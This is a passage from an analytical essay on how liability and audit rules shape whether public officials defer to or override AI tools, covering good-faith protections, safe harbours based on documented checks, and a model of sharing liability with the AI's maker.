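Colorado's test suits defensive deference unusually well. A detective who seeks a warrant despite thinking the match is wrong lacks a good-faith belief that the arrest is lawful. An overtrusting detective has that belief, though the employer might call it unreasonable. But the employer makes the decision, and it gains at most $25,000 by finding that its own officer acted in bad faith, so it may prefer to avoid conflict with its staff. The law also penalises only officers whose conduct violates someone's rights, which will seldom include those who wrongly ignored an AI.

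There is no good evidence on how either system affects officials' conduct. The four-state study that included Colorado did not measure how officers did their jobs. The German managers surveyed by Artinger and colleagues often made defensive decisions even under the recourse rule, and few gave legal consequences as an important reason. Recourse rules may therefore be fair to officials and victims but have little effect on defensive behaviour, because many officials are protecting themselves from something other than legal consequences.

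A gross negligence standard may also be less even-handed in practice than in principle. A warning on file helps to prove that an official who overrode it was reckless, but there is no similar evidence against an official who followed a wrong output despite private doubts, unless they wrote the doubts down.

### Good-faith protection for buying and using AI

Another approach is to promise officials that they won't be punished for an honest attempt to use something new. South Korea has a general protection of this kind. Under its Board of Audit and Inspection Act, the national auditor does not seek to discipline officials for the results of work they actively carried out in the public interest, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. Officials can also consult an audit body in advance, and they are normally protected if they follow its opinion.

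A protection like this could help an official who is afraid to buy a useful AI tool because a failed project would attract auditors. It covers discipline but not a victim's claim for damages, which is appropriate if the official fears auditors. But it favours action, because an official who studies a tool carefully and decides not to buy it may find it harder to show that they were "active" than one who signs the contract. Italy's temporary shield similarly protected officials more for harmful decisions than for harmful delays.

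Officials also need different protection when buying a tool than when using it. When buying one, an official can reasonably rely on tests and on the vendor's answers to good questions. But having bought the tool in good faith doesn't excuse ignoring errors once they start to appear. The managers in the Michigan unemployment case were sued over what they allegedly did after learning that most of the fraud findings were false.

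Good faith alone is too generous a test for frontline officials. A detective who believes that face recognition never fails is acting in good faith and may never check its results. The defensive detective lacks good faith, but proving that requires evidence of what the detective believed. Legal protection is easier to apply when it depends on officials' actions rather than their beliefs.

### When a safe harbour rewards deference

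A safe harbour protects anyone who meets certain conditions from liability. If the condition is following an approved AI tool, the rule encourages the overtrust it should reduce, because officials who think the output is wrong are protected only if they follow it anyway. Even requiring a supervisor's approval may not help. In the earlier example, a line-up and an approval that revealed nothing new raised the threshold for overriding the AI from 80% to 95%.

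The safe harbour could depend on documented checking instead. Suppose an official faces a 40% chance of a penalty for an error made without checking and 5% for an error made after a proper check, regardless of what the AI recommended. If the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is wrong, following it unchecked carries a 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% chance of a penalty, and overriding it unchecked carries a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance. If a check would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 10%, the chance of a penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The official then has a strong reason to check, and no selfish reason afterwards to favour following the AI or overriding it.

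Officials who took the same care would need the same protection whether or not they used the AI. If only AI users qualified, staff would have a reason to use it even when it did not help. If AI users had to meet extra conditions, staff would have a reason to avoid it.

One weakness is that officials can document a check they never made, or one that could not have changed their minds. An agency can test for this by counting how often checks lead to a different decision. If an earlier trial showed that one in ten fraud flags is false, 500 genuine checks should clear about 50 people. A team that has cleared only two is probably not checking properly. The agency could also put known errors into training cases, as the recruitment experiment did, and see who finds them. Neither method works well for cases like murder investigations, where a detective may see only a few comparable cases in a career.

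### Sharing liability with the maker

These rules concern the official and the agency, but Obidzinski and Oytana ask when the AI's maker should bear part of the liability. Their June 2025 model has a single maker, who chooses the AI's accuracy and price, and one user. In one of their examples, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the user is a doctor who can make an effort to find out whether an intensive treatment would benefit this patient if the prediction is right.

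The lawmaker first decides what share of any loss falls on the user. The maker then chooses the AI's accuracy and price. The user buys it, sees the prediction and decides how much effort to make. If the prediction is unfavourable, the user always takes the safe option. If it is favourable, the user takes the risky option unless the effort has shown that there is nothing to gain.

Let q be the AI's accuracy, v the chance that the risky option brings a benefit when the prediction is right, and c the loss when the prediction is wrong. Discovering that there is nothing to gain prevents an expected loss of

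(1 − q) × (1 − v) × c

If the AI is 80% accurate, v is 50% and the loss is $100,000, this comes to 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $10,000. A user who bears all the liability and knows the AI's true accuracy will value the effort at $10,000, just as society does. If the same user instead thinks the AI is 90% accurate, they will value the effort at only $5,000 and make too little of it.

Moving a fifth of the liability to the maker seems to make this worse, because the user now values the effort at $4,000. But it could help by changing what the maker does. The maker charges what the user thinks the AI is worth, so if users overestimate each improvement in accuracy, the maker can profit from improvements that cost more than they are worth. Bearing some liability leads the maker to spend less on accuracy. If the user notices and lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 90% to below 87.5%, they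 will again value the effort at more than $5,000.

If users instead see improvements as smaller than they are, the maker invests too little, and giving the maker more liability could raise or lower accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore don't recommend shared liability in every case where users trust AI too much. They derive a condition under which sharing some liability with the maker is better than leaving it all with the user, but a lawmaker would need to know a lot about users' beliefs to tell whether that condition holds. They also find that users who underestimate AI make too much effort when they bear full liability, and that sharing it may or may not help.

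One alternative is a negligence rule, under which the maker pays only if the AI falls below a minimum standard of accuracy. Courts would struggle to set the right minimum or to see how much the maker had invested, and makers might misjudge what courts would require. A minimum also can't stop a maker from spending too much on accuracy.

The model fits frontline officials poorly in several ways. Its user pays for missed benefits as well as harm, so full liability covers both kinds of error, but real officials seldom have to pay for a benefit someone never received or a crime nobody prevented. In the model, the user's effort can't reveal that a prediction is wrong, which is what a detective most needs to find out about a face match. The model also predicts that an official whose employer pays everything will make no effort. Many officials do make an effort, so they must have other reasons.

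The flight experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether overtrust is an exaggerated belief in the machine's accuracy. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated its accuracy at about 82% on average. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they still followed it in most of the cases where accurate instruments showed it was wrong.
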